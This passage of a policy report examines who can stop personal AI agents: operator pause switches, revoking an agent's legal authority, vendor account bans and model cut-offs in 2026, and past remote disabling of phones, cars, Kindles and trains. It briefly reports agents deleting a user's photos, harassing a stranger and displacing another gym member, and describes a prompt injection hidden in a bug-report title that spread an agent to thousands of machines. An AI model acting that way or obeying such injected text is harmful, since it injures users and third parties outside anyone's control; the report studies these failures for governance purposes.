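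These counts cover publicised incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail in use. The collection also includes many systems that are not personal agents, such as chatbots, company systems and a Tesla. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 in all. The 23 they found all fit the existing types of failure, so the omission affects the counts more than the categories.

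Better controls could come from regulation. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and proposed that the law could require features such as ways to pause or stop an agent and take over its task. They acknowledge that designers of a pause button must also decide whether the agent should drop an action halfway, finish the current step or roll it back. They also suggest that regulators start with features that developers have little commercial reason to build. Stop buttons may not come first by that test, because customers want them anyway.

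### When the operator does not notice, does not care or is out of reach

Even a perfect stop control doesn't help an operator who sees no reason to use it. According to Wang and colleagues, one user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs was gone. O'Reilly points out that an attacker who controls an agent through an exposed panel can also filter its messages and change its replies before the operator reads them. The operator would then have to decide whether to stop the agent based on evidence the attacker supplied.

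Sometimes a computer's owner does not know an agent is there. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began in January 2026. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report that Cline's own AI system read, then exploited other flaws to slip a package into an official update. Thousands of systems ended up with an unrequested copy of OpenClaw that had full access. Operator-only control means little on such a machine because its owner never chose to be an operator.

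An operator who knows about the harm may still have little reason to act, because other people bear it. When asked to undo what it had done in the gym case, the agent reported that it could not restore the other member's place on the waiting list, but Andrew, the operator, had lost nothing. In the matplotlib case, the operator left the agent running for six days after its attack.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses this incentive with an economic model. A user, the company supplying an agent and an online platform each decide how much to invest before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can ban agents at will, the user and the supplier invest too little, because the platform could shut them out after they have spent the money. Giving users an unconditional right to employ agents reduces that problem, but the supplier then spends too little on safety, because the platform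 and third parties bear part of the losses from a failure. Someone running an agent at home makes many of the safety decisions that the model assigns to the supplier, so the same reasoning should apply when they choose between a cautious set-up and a convenient one.

Zhang and Xu prefer an arrangement in which an agent that meets a published risk standard gets protected access to the user's accounts, and the platform can refuse one that does not. They chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the mechanism, so the results cannot show how large the benefit would be. Their argument concerns access to accounts and does not settle who may shut down the program on someone's computer. But it does give a reason why even decent operators should not have the only say when other people carry the risk.

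Liability could correct the incentive if the injured person could find the operator and the operator could pay. An injured person can't sue an anonymous operator or ask them to stop the agent. An operator may also be in hospital, on a long flight or dead while the agent's scheduled jobs keep running on their home computer. If someone else is in the house and knows which computer runs the agent, they can unplug it.

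### Ending the agent's authority

Stopping the program also differs from ending its power to commit the operator. In agency law, an agent is a person who can bind another, the principal, for instance by making a contract in the principal's name, and the principal can withdraw that authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent, so the rules apply to software only by analogy. The analogy is useful because the rules cover outsiders who have not heard that the authority has ended.

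Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. Withdrawing actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a man had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his account. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority. The trader, unaware of this, kept supplying her, and the court held the husband liable for the bill.

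Suppose the operator in the car-buying example decides on Monday that the agent may no longer buy anything. A forgotten copy on a second machine accepts a dealer's offer on Tuesday. The dealer, who has been negotiating with the agent for a week with the operator's approval, may be able to hold the operator to the deal. Stopping every copy on Monday would prevent that but would not cancel an acceptance sent on Sunday. An operator who wants to be safe has to stop the program and tell the people it has been dealing with that it no longer has authority to buy.

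Blycha and colleagues propose to close this gap with a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent would have a registry entry tying it to an identified person or organisation, and would carry digital credentials derived from that entry. Each participating organisation's software would check the agent's credential before accepting an action. If the principal revoked the agent's authority, the system would invalidate its credentials and those of any sub-agents it had created, then notify the other participants. A participant that missed the notice would stop accepting the credential when it expired, so the expiry date would limit how long the agent could go on making commitments. The program might still be running, but participants would reject its actions. The system would record both when the authority ended and when the program stopped. It could also narrow what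 the agent may do where a complete stop would cause serious loss.

This would help an operator who has lost control of an agent, and the registry would help a victim looking for an anonymous one. But the design works only among participants. An unregistered agent could still email a stranger whose inbox doesn't check for credentials. Blycha and colleagues accept that a registry entry could not count as notice to outsiders without new legislation, and they list testing the design in practice among their open questions.

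Zhang and Xu propose a simpler control that a mail company or shop could offer on its own. The account holder should be able to end an agent's access without closing the account, and this should cancel the agent's credentials and halt any pending automated actions. They would also require separate confirmation for risky steps, including irreversible payments, the deletion of important data and messages that materially affect other people. If Yue's mail provider had enforced such a rule, her agent would have had to wait for her confirmation even if it had lost her instruction.

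### A remote switch that belongs to the owner

A remote switch that only the operator can use would let them stop an agent running at home while they are out at dinner. Smartphones have had a similar switch for years. California's Senate Bill 962, passed in 2014, requires smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to come with a way for the owner to lock them remotely after a theft. The lock must disable calls, texts, browsing and apps but leave emergency calls available, survive a factory reset, and be reversible if the owner gets the phone back.

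The law also gives the owner control of the lock. During set-up the phone must prompt the owner to turn the lock on, an arrangement usually described as on by default. The owner may opt out at any time, but no one else may do so unless the owner has chosen them. A government agency that wants to use the lock to cut off someone's communications must follow a separate California statute, which generally requires a court order first. The judge must find probable cause of unlawful use and a serious, immediate danger to the public, and the order must be narrowly tailored to protect lawful speech. In an extreme emergency the agency may act first, but it must normally apply to a court within six hours.

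Phone theft fell sharply around this time. *Consumer Reports* estimated that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. Both figures predate the California requirement, so they can't show what the law achieved. They are better evidence about Activation Lock, a similar feature that Apple introduced voluntarily in September 2013.

New York's attorney general published a more useful comparison in June 2014. In the first five months of that year, robberies involving Apple products in New York City fell by 19% from the same period in 2013, and thefts from the person fell by 29%. But all robberies in the city fell by 10% and all thefts from the person by 18%, so around half of the decline might have happened anyway. Over the same period, robberies and thefts involving Samsung phones, most of which lacked such a lock, rose by more than 40%. Better policing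 and the mobile networks' shared blacklist of stolen phones should have protected Samsung owners too, so they are less likely to explain the improvement. However, Samsung phones were also becoming more common, and some thieves may have switched to stealing them. The lock probably protected iPhone owners, but the fall in Apple thefts overstates the benefit to the public as a whole.

A personal agent could have an equivalent pause button on the operator's phone, enabled by default, that pauses the agent program without going through the model. With one, Yue would not have had to run to stop her agent. The button would also give attackers another channel to exploit, so the operator should be able to remove it, as a phone owner can. The comparison with a phone lock fails when the operator is misusing the agent. A phone owner is glad to use the lock because it works against a thief, but when an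 operator has ordered an agent to harass a stranger, the only person who can pause it wants it to continue.

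## What can a vendor switch off, and should it be allowed to?

An agent ordered to harass a stranger needs a model to write the messages. If that model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor can cut off the agent's access without the operator's consent. Vendors cut off many personal agents in 2026, although the most publicized cases were about cost. A vendor has much less power over an agent if the operator has already downloaded the model.

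### What each measure can reach

A vendor can close an account, refuse requests from a particular agent program, retire a model, push an update, block an add-on or end a licence. The effect depends on where the program and the model run.

| Vendor's measure | Fully hosted agent | Program at home, hosted model | Program and open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Stops the whole agent | Stops that vendor's models, but a backup from another vendor can take over | No effect |
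| Refusing an agent program | Rarely arises, because the vendor supplies the program | Stops the requests that the vendor recognises as coming from that program | No effect |
| Retiring a model | The vendor substitutes another model or ends the service | The operator has to choose another model | The downloaded copy keeps working |
| Pushing an update | Takes effect at once | Takes effect if the operator installs it or has allowed automatic updates | Same as for a hosted model |
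| Blocking an add-on | Removes it from the agent | Stops new downloads, and disables installed copies only if the program checks a blocklist | Same as for a hosted model |
| Ending a licence | Usually means closing the account | Ends access to the model, while an open-source program keeps running | May make further use unlawful but does not stop it |

A vendor can often take milder steps before closing an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access, on suspicion of a violation alone. After a ban, someone running an agent on a home computer can resume by signing up with another vendor. If the agent is fully hosted, the vendor also holds its memory. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation.

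A vendor can refuse one agent program while serving others only if it can recognise that program. VentureBeat reports that early in 2026 Anthropic introduced "client fingerprinting", which identifies the software sending a request, to stop outside programs from taking the place of Claude Code, its own coding agent. An operator can try to get round such a check by sending requests through a program the vendor accepts.

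When a vendor retires a hosted model, an agent set up to use it gets error messages until the operator picks another model. Vendors can also retire a way of reaching their models. FOSS Force (2026) reported in May that Google was ending free access to its models through Gemini CLI, an open-source command-line agent. Business licences and paid keys continued to work. Anyone could keep a copy of the program, but it would no longer be able to use Google's models without one of these.

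The maker of an agent program can disable part of it through an update. After Google restricted OpenClaw users in February, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that the program would drop support for Google. Operators could stay on the old version or, because the code is open, restore Google support themselves. Automatic updates would give the maker more control, but they would also give that control to anyone who hijacked them, as in the attack on Cline that put OpenClaw on thousands of computers.

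When ClawHub removed malicious skills, it protected only people who had not yet installed them. A store can also disable installed copies if the program regularly downloads a list of banned add-ons and blocks any it finds, as Firefox does. Such a list could have kept the fake TradingView skills from loading again, though it would not have recovered any stolen passwords. This check can protect an operator who is the victim of a skill, but an operator who installed the skill to harm someone else could delete the check from an open-source program.

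Ending a licence changes what the operator may lawfully do, but it stops the software only if the software checks that the licence is still valid. A closed-source program can contact its vendor each time it starts and shut down if it doesn't receive approval. Lawyers call it "electronic self-help" when a supplier remotely disables a product to enforce its own claims without going to court.

### Google's restrictions in February

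Google's paid AI plans include Antigravity, a coding platform. Some subscribers, including people on the $250-a-month plan, reused their Antigravity login in OpenClaw so that their agents could use Google's Gemini models at a flat price. According to *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users* (2026), a subscriber's complaint on Google's developer forum, Google began blocking such users in mid-February with an error message that cited its terms of service.

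PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google sent no warning emails. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote on X that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had degraded the service for other customers, and that Google had to shut off access quickly. On many of the blocked accounts, more than 90% of the traffic came through outside programs. "Malicious" usually implies an intent to harm, but Mohan was describing an overloaded service, and he acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the terms.

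Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, not Gmail or its other services. Some users reported losing Gemini CLI as well, and a few said Google had disabled their whole account. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) points to one who had connected Gmail to OpenClaw but was not using Antigravity with it. These reports come from the users themselves, and the notice that another user posted mentions a policy violation without naming OpenClaw. If the reports are right, Google cut off far more than the model. A company that supplies an agent's model, its mailbox and the login for other services can withdraw all of them in a single decision.

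On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring all Antigravity accounts it had restricted for using outside tools, and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. Until then, getting access back had been haphazard. One user complained in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* that they had submitted the appeal form several times without a response. Another wrote in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* that they had corrected the offending setting the evening before the block but lost access anyway, which halted conservation work for a non-profit.

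Google kept the rule and added OpenClaw by name to the tools that subscribers may not use with an Antigravity login. It told subscribers to use an API key instead. An API lets a program call a model directly, and the customer normally pays for each use.

### Anthropic's cut-off in April and its partial reversal

Anthropic made a similar change on 4 April. According to the customer email reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, subscriptions would stop covering outside agent programs, starting with OpenClaw, at noon Pacific time that day. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change on X late on Friday, 3 April. Steinberger and an investor, Dave Morin, had tried to negotiate and, by their account, won a one-week delay.

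Cherny explained that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the API cost of one OpenClaw agent working all day at $1,000 to $5,000, while Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200 a month.

Operators could keep using Claude with OpenClaw if they paid for "extra usage" on top of their subscription or supplied an API key. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance. Even so, some users reported that their costs rose by a factor of 10 to 50. An increase that large may force a hobbyist to shut down their agent, just as a ban would.

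The cut-off was also incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that subscribers could still run OpenClaw by sending its requests through Claude Code.

On 13 May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside agent programs again from 15 June, but through a separate monthly credit, with use charged at API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* records many angry replies. Zed (2026), whose code editor works with such agents, listed the credits for individual plans as $20, $100 and $200. It warned that costs would rise sharply for heavy users, because a subscription had been buying roughly 15 to 30 times as much agent use as the same money would at API prices. The plan would also have stopped outside programs from running through Claude Code at no extra charge.

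Anthropic paused the plan before it took effect. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". In practice, this seems to depend on how the app connects. Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) recounts that in July a blogger logged in to Pi, another agent program, directly with a Claude subscription and got a warning that Anthropic would charge for its use per token. Anthropic probably counts requests as subscription use if they pass through its own tools, but not if they come from a program that logs in by itself. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, which operators can use with an API key.

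Neither company gave harm to outsiders as its reason. Google's other customers did suffer from slow service, but both companies were willing to serve the same agent, with the same instructions, through the API. Whether an agent harassed strangers or sorted invoices, it would have kept its model only if its operator could afford the higher price.

### Bans for misuse

Vendors also ban people for what they do with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose set-up resembled an ambitious personal agent. Thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule. The group saved its target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, and parts of the operation kept running while the operators were away.

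The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took bulk personal data on students from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. The ban cut the group off from Claude, but it could not recover the stolen data. Any target lists and passwords stored on the operators' own computers could still be used with another model.

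Anthropic also banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Some of its affiliates had found that they could carry on without their own accounts by using API keys for AI services that they found when they broke into companies. They used one of these keys for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

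When an attacker uses a stolen key, closing the attacker's own account achieves little. The vendor has to cancel the key, which also stops any agent the rightful owner was running with it.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it is describing its own successes. They are good evidence that a vendor can find organised attackers among its customers, but weaker evidence that it can find an operator whose agent pesters one person, because that involves far less traffic and nothing as recognisable as a break-in.

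### Models that nobody can recall

A vendor cannot switch off a model that runs on the operator's own hardware. The program that loads an open-weight model needs no permission from the vendor. The vendor can take the files off its website, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. When the company Runway deleted its download page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, other people put the same files back online.

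Some makers have claimed a power to intervene after release. The developers of Stable Diffusion released it in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids uses such as harassing or defaming people. As far as the law permits, the licensor reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". The licensor may also update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

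The developers supplied no way to enforce this clause. The model files do not contact the licensor and cannot receive an instruction to stop. The licensor has no list of everyone who has a copy, and a user can decline every update or disconnect the computer from the internet. If the licensor added a check to its own software for running the model, users could load the same files with different software. A check would be hard to avoid only if the licensor kept an essential part of the model on its own server, and then the model would no longer be open-weight.

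The clause can still have some legal effect. Someone who uses the model to harass people breaks the licence, and the licensor could sue or ask a website to take down a copy. But to sue, the licensor would have to find the user, and Shambaugh had difficulty finding the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun. A licensor may also have little reason to sue over harm to a stranger.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. The gap is wider for an agent that runs entirely at home, because the strongest open-weight models are much too large for an ordinary computer. The two open-weight models that Ollama recommends for OpenClaw fit on a single graphics card. An operator who wants a larger one usually rents access from a hosting company. That company can cut the operator off, but it cannot stop a competitor from offering the same model.

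### Should the vendor decide?

Vendors can act quickly because they can close an account without finding out where the operator lives or waiting for a court. In Perez's count, platforms and cloud providers stopped slightly more systems than built-in mechanisms did. When someone is receiving abuse from an anonymous agent, the company behind the model may be the only party that can both identify the account and stop it.

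A sudden cut-off can also do damage by leaving a task, such as a change of insurance, half finished. The vendor can see the text the agent sends to the model, but it cannot finish the task because it does not control the necessary accounts. If the agent is attacking someone, the interruption is worth that risk. If the agent is only using too much computing power, the vendor can slow it down instead.

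A vendor can also see patterns that no single victim could. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the course of a year, and compared their methods with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. But a vendor finds these patterns by monitoring what its customers send, and a personal agent sends it private mail, including mail from people who never agreed to the vendor's terms. Each vendor also sees only part of an agent's activity if the operator switches between several vendors' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

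Vendors' expertise is another reason to trust them with the decision. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates suspicious activity, tries to establish who is behind it and bans the accounts. Few courts or police forces could do this as competently. But most bans can't involve that much work, because there are too many of them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

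Users appealed 398,000 times in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. These figures can't show how many bans were wrong. Many people with a good case may never appeal, and much of the total may be bans on people who open accounts in bulk for spam or fraud, who don't appeal either. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons that may not involve harm, such as signing up from a country it does not serve. Still, the 42,000 successful appeals show that mistakes are common enough to matter. An operator whose agent pays bills and answers mail would need a quick decision, but Anthropic's help page warns that its replies are taking longer than usual.

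The 2026 cut-offs also exposed a conflict of interest. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, which competes with both Google and Anthropic. Google's restrictions became news about a week later, and Anthropic's took effect seven weeks after his announcement. Anthropic's subscriptions still included its own agent program, Claude Code. Steinberger, by then working for a rival, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source software.

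Cost is a credible explanation for what both companies did. A vendor loses money when an agent on a $200 monthly plan uses $1,000 worth of computing in a day, whoever wrote the program. But the restrictions also favoured the companies' own products, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced their decisions. The same doubt would arise if a vendor shut out a competitor's agent program, citing safety. Zhang and Xu's point that arbitrary bans discourage investment applies to model vendors as well as platforms.

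Competition gives customers some protection. While Anthropic was tightening its terms, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of its coding agent, Codex. The Decoder suggests that a possible price war and the company's planned stock market listing contributed to Anthropic's retreat in June. Competition doesn't protect people harmed by a customer's agent, because they are not the vendor's customers, and a vendor worried about losing business may hesitate to ban someone who spends a lot. It also doesn't help when a government orders a vendor to withdraw a model, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models, also in June.

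It seems right to let vendors deny their models to anyone they have good reason to believe is harming others, since otherwise they would have to keep supplying the means of harm. They should give their reasons and offer a quick appeal afterwards. A shortage of capacity or money justifies less. A vendor facing one can limit usage immediately and give a few weeks' notice before cutting off access completely, so that operators can finish open tasks and move elsewhere. Disabling a program on someone's own computer needs a stronger justification than either, because it goes beyond withholding the vendor's own service.

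Each cut-off also gives operators a reason to depend less on vendors. Axios reports that some OpenClaw users looked into local models after the April change, and Zed listed local models among its customers' options in May. A vendor can't ban an operator for misuse once that operator has moved to a local model to save money, so cutting off thousands of harmless agents over cost weakens the vendor's ability to stop a harmful one.

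Vendors could answer that most people will stay because hosted models are better, which is probably true for difficult work. The attackers in Anthropic's report stole keys to use Claude, so losing access evidently mattered to them. For harassment, hosted models have a much smaller advantage, because a model that fits on a home graphics card can write an unwanted email every morning.

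## What happened when companies remotely disabled products people had bought?

Companies have been disabling things their customers own for well over a decade. In *The Internet of Torts*, law professor Crootof (2019) uses the term "remote interference" for a company changing how a connected device works from a distance, either by sending it an update or by ending a service it depends on. Crootof grants that this can help the owner. Tesla once shortened a car's braking distance by nineteen feet with an update, and a lender that can disable a car may lend to someone it would otherwise turn down.

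Companies have disabled products because they were dangerous, because the buyer seemed to owe money, because of disputes over copyright and repair, and because the company was closing a service. The reason heavily affected how much warning owners got and how often the company was wrong.

### A phone that could catch fire

Samsung's Galaxy Note7 is probably the strongest case for remote disabling, because its battery could overheat and burn. In September 2016, after reports of dozens of fires, Samsung and the US phone networks asked owners to return it. By early December, Samsung had recovered 93% of the phones sold in the United States. Fortune (2016) reported that Samsung planned to send the remaining phones an update, starting on 19 December, that would stop them from charging or working as mobile devices.

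Samsung decided to disable the remaining Note 7 phones, but the networks distributed the update, and Verizon, the largest, initially refused to. Fortune quotes Verizon's objection that some customers had no other phone and might be unable to reach family or emergency services. Verizon reversed its decision within a week, as Pressman (2016) reported in *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*. Its revised statement (Verizon, 2016) scheduled the update for 5 January so that customers could still call for help while travelling over the holidays. This gave them about three weeks' warning, but their phones might have caught fire during that time.

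Some owners avoided the update altogether. Thousands of Verizon customers were still using the phone in mid-January, according to *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017). Verizon then redirected all their outgoing calls, except those to 911, to customer service. This addressed Verizon's original objection better than the update did, because it made the phone nearly useless but still let customers reach emergency services. Verizon also said it might bill these customers for the full price of the phone, because they had already been refunded. Those who returned it could get a credit of up to $100.

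Samsung had little risk of disabling the wrong phones, because every Note7 was under recall and it could identify the dangerous ones by model name alone. The vendor of an AI agent would have to look at what each copy did, because two copies of the same program can be doing entirely different things.

### Cars and missed payments

Some lenders require borrowers with poor credit to have a starter-interrupt device wired into the car, which lets the lender sound warning beeps or prevent the engine from starting. A missed payment used to lead to a long negotiation, because sending someone to repossess a car is expensive. In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, Crootof describes lenders disabling cars within days of a missed payment. She cites press reports of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room and of cars that stopped while idling at an intersection.

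The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, found that some had disabled the cars of people who were not behind on their payments. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) attributes this to errors in the companies' systems. Borrowers were also harmed by false late-payment warnings, which beeped every time they started the car, often for several days, and made them look behind on the loan to any passenger. Some may have stopped driving because they expected the car to be disabled.

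The CFPB did not name those companies, but it later sued one, USASF Servicing, which handled loans for a chain of dealerships in the southeastern United States. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024) describes a policy under which the device beeped for the first four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. From 2016 on, USASF wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. In at least 5,200 of those cases the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, and in at least 1,500 more USASF had told the borrower it would not disable the car. It also sounded more than 71,000 false warnings. USASF blamed programming errors, poor communication between its systems and human error.

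USASF went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit, so no trial tested these figures, though the company had already admitted the main ones to the CFPB. The opinion doesn't give the number of correct activations, so the error rate is unknown. But a company that makes thousands of mistakes under a simple rule about payment dates would probably make more under a rule about whether an agent's emails amount to harassment.

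The court did not order a remedy until November 2024, when it awarded consumers $32.6 million and imposed a $10 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. These sums covered overcharging and wrongful repossession as well as the disabled cars. The CFPB had valued each wrongful disabling at $500, and the judge at first refused to accept that figure without better evidence. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Former Georgia-based auto-loan servicer USASF ordered to pay $42M after lawsuit* lists $25.5 million of the total as compensatory damages. Borrowers may receive only part of the award, because a bankrupt company's creditors have to share whatever is left.

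In 2010, police in Austin, Texas, said that a 20-year-old former employee of a car dealership had remotely disabled the ignitions or set off the horns of more than 100 cars, as Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*. The dealership had closed his account when he left, but he allegedly used a colleague's. According to a news report quoted by Schneier (2010) in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the remote-disabling device and worked through it alphabetically.

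One employee's password was evidently enough to disable a hundred cars. Drivers missed work and paid for tow trucks, and some disconnected their batteries to silence the horn. At first, neither the drivers nor the dealership could tell that someone had disabled the cars deliberately, and the dealership assumed they had mechanical faults.

### Books, trains and game consoles

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers without warning. A seller without the rights to the books had put them in Amazon's store. Engadget's *Amazon remotely deletes Orwell e-books from Kindles, unpersons reportedly unhappy* (2009) reports Amazon's explanation that it removed the copies and refunded the buyers after the rights holder complained.

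Amazon's deletion of Orwell books affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (AFP, 2009). One belonged to Justin Gawronski, a high school student who had made notes on *1984* for a summer assignment. The notes survived but referred to passages that were no longer on his Kindle. Gawronski sued, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Amazon offered to restore the books with their notes, or to pay $30.

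Amazon seems to have been right that the copies were unlawful, but it was wrong to take them from readers because of what the seller had done. It could have stopped further sales and compensated the rights holder instead. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reproduces the settlement, in which Amazon promised not to delete or modify works on Kindles in the United States unless the user agrees, the user asks for a refund or fails to pay, a court or regulator orders it, or it is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or the network, for example from harmful code. Amazon also paid $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who gave part of it to charity.

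Locks in Polish trains made by Newag may have served the company's commercial interests, though Newag denies installing them. The trade publication RailTarget reports that in spring 2022 the first of eleven Newag Impuls trains belonging to a railway in Lower Silesia stopped working around the time of a mandatory overhaul, for which the railway had hired an independent workshop, SPS. More than half of the trains eventually stood idle, and the railway had to change its timetable.

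SPS brought in Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who examined the trains' software and found that it locked the trains under certain conditions. Woźniak describes several of these in *Newag admits*. Some trains locked when their GPS position fell within areas that included independent workshops. Standing still for more than 21 days could also trigger a lock. One train, due for service at an independent workshop in November 2021, locked itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. Poland's national computer emergency team found Dragon Sector's analysis credible.

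The conditions for disabling these trains were already in their software, so nobody had to send a command. Dragon Sector unlocked most of them by changing stored settings. They left the train with the date lock alone because removing the lock meant changing the program itself, and the train would then have needed new certification before running on public tracks.

Newag (2025) blames faults in the trains on unauthorised interference by hackers, who it says have endangered passengers. Newag also sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement, demanding almost six million złotys (about €1.4 million). In that suit, which opened in August 2024, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier suggestion that they might have introduced the locks themselves. Dragon Sector's explanation fits the dates and locations much better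 than Newag's, but it doesn't establish who at Newag, if anyone, ordered the locks.

Nintendo's US user agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to bypass or tamper with the protections on their consoles and games, and says that Nintendo may make the device of anyone who does so "permanently unusable in whole or in part". The clause does not promise a warning or a hearing. The milder European version refers to a digital product becoming unusable, not the console.

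Nintendo has done less than the clause allows. After the Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, people who had used a cartridge that can hold copied games reported that Nintendo had barred their consoles from its online services. The consoles could still play physical games offline. One owner reported being banned after playing second-hand cartridges, and got the ban lifted by showing Nintendo's support staff the listing for the sale. Nintendo could tell that something was wrong with a game's identity code, but not which of the game's owners had copied the game.

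### When the company closes the service

The Revolv hub was a $300 box that controlled lights, locks and other devices in the home. Nest, then part of the same group as Google, bought Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In early 2016, Nest announced on Revolv's website that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May, although Revolv had advertised a lifetime subscription. The hubs were undamaged, but they depended on servers that Nest was shutting down to concentrate on other products.

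The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into Nest's decision to disable Revolv hubs. In a July 2016 letter, its staff said that making the hubs useless could cause customers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid. The staff closed the inquiry without action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds.

In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had failed and that Moxie, its $800 robot companion for children, could stop working within days. The company had no money for refunds. Moxie needed the company's servers to reach the AI model that generated its conversation. Before those servers closed, Embodied supplied an update that let the robot connect to OpenMoxie, open-source software that a family could run on a home computer.

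OpenMoxie gave parents who could manage the installation a working robot. It also moved control into the house, much as OpenClaw does for an agent. But the robot still relied on OpenAI's models for conversation, using the family's own key, so OpenAI, rather than Embodied, could now cut off its speech. Each robot also had to receive the update before Embodied's service shut down.

| Case | Who decided | Warning | What went wrong | Remedy |
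|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note7 | Samsung, with a delay by Verizon | 10 days, or about 3 weeks at Verizon | Thousands of owners avoided the update | Refund or exchange, plus a credit |
| USASF | Loan company's staff and systems | Usually four days of beeps | At least 7,500 wrongful stops | Court award against a bankrupt company |
| Austin cars | Former employee, according to police | None | Over 100 customers affected | Arrest and a criminal charge |
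| Kindle | Amazon, after a complaint | None | Readers lost books and the use of their notes | Refund, then restoration or $30 |
| Impuls trains | Disputed | None | Trains stood idle | Outside researchers unlocked them |
| Nintendo | Nintendo | A clause in the agreement | Reported ban of a second-hand buyer | Customer support lifted the ban |
| Revolv | Nest | Several weeks, on a website | Every hub lost its service | Full refunds |
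| Moxie | Embodied, out of money | Possibly only days | Families faced losing the robot's service | Local software, no general refunds |

Samsung gave owners of a phone that could start a fire some of the longest notice in the table, but Amazon gave none before deleting an unlicensed novel. The seriousness of the danger doesn't explain this difference. Samsung had to persuade other companies to distribute its update, and one of them objected publicly, while Amazon could delete the books by itself.

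### Locks that the owner may not remove

The owners of the Polish trains could hire someone to unlock them, but in the United States, removing such a lock can be illegal even for the product's owner.

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical controls on how people use a copyrighted work, such as encryption that lets an e-book open only on an approved account. The software in a car or console is also copyrighted, and manufacturers protect it in similar ways. For example, a console may run only software digitally signed by the console's maker. An owner who wants to delete a remote lock from the software must first get past this protection.

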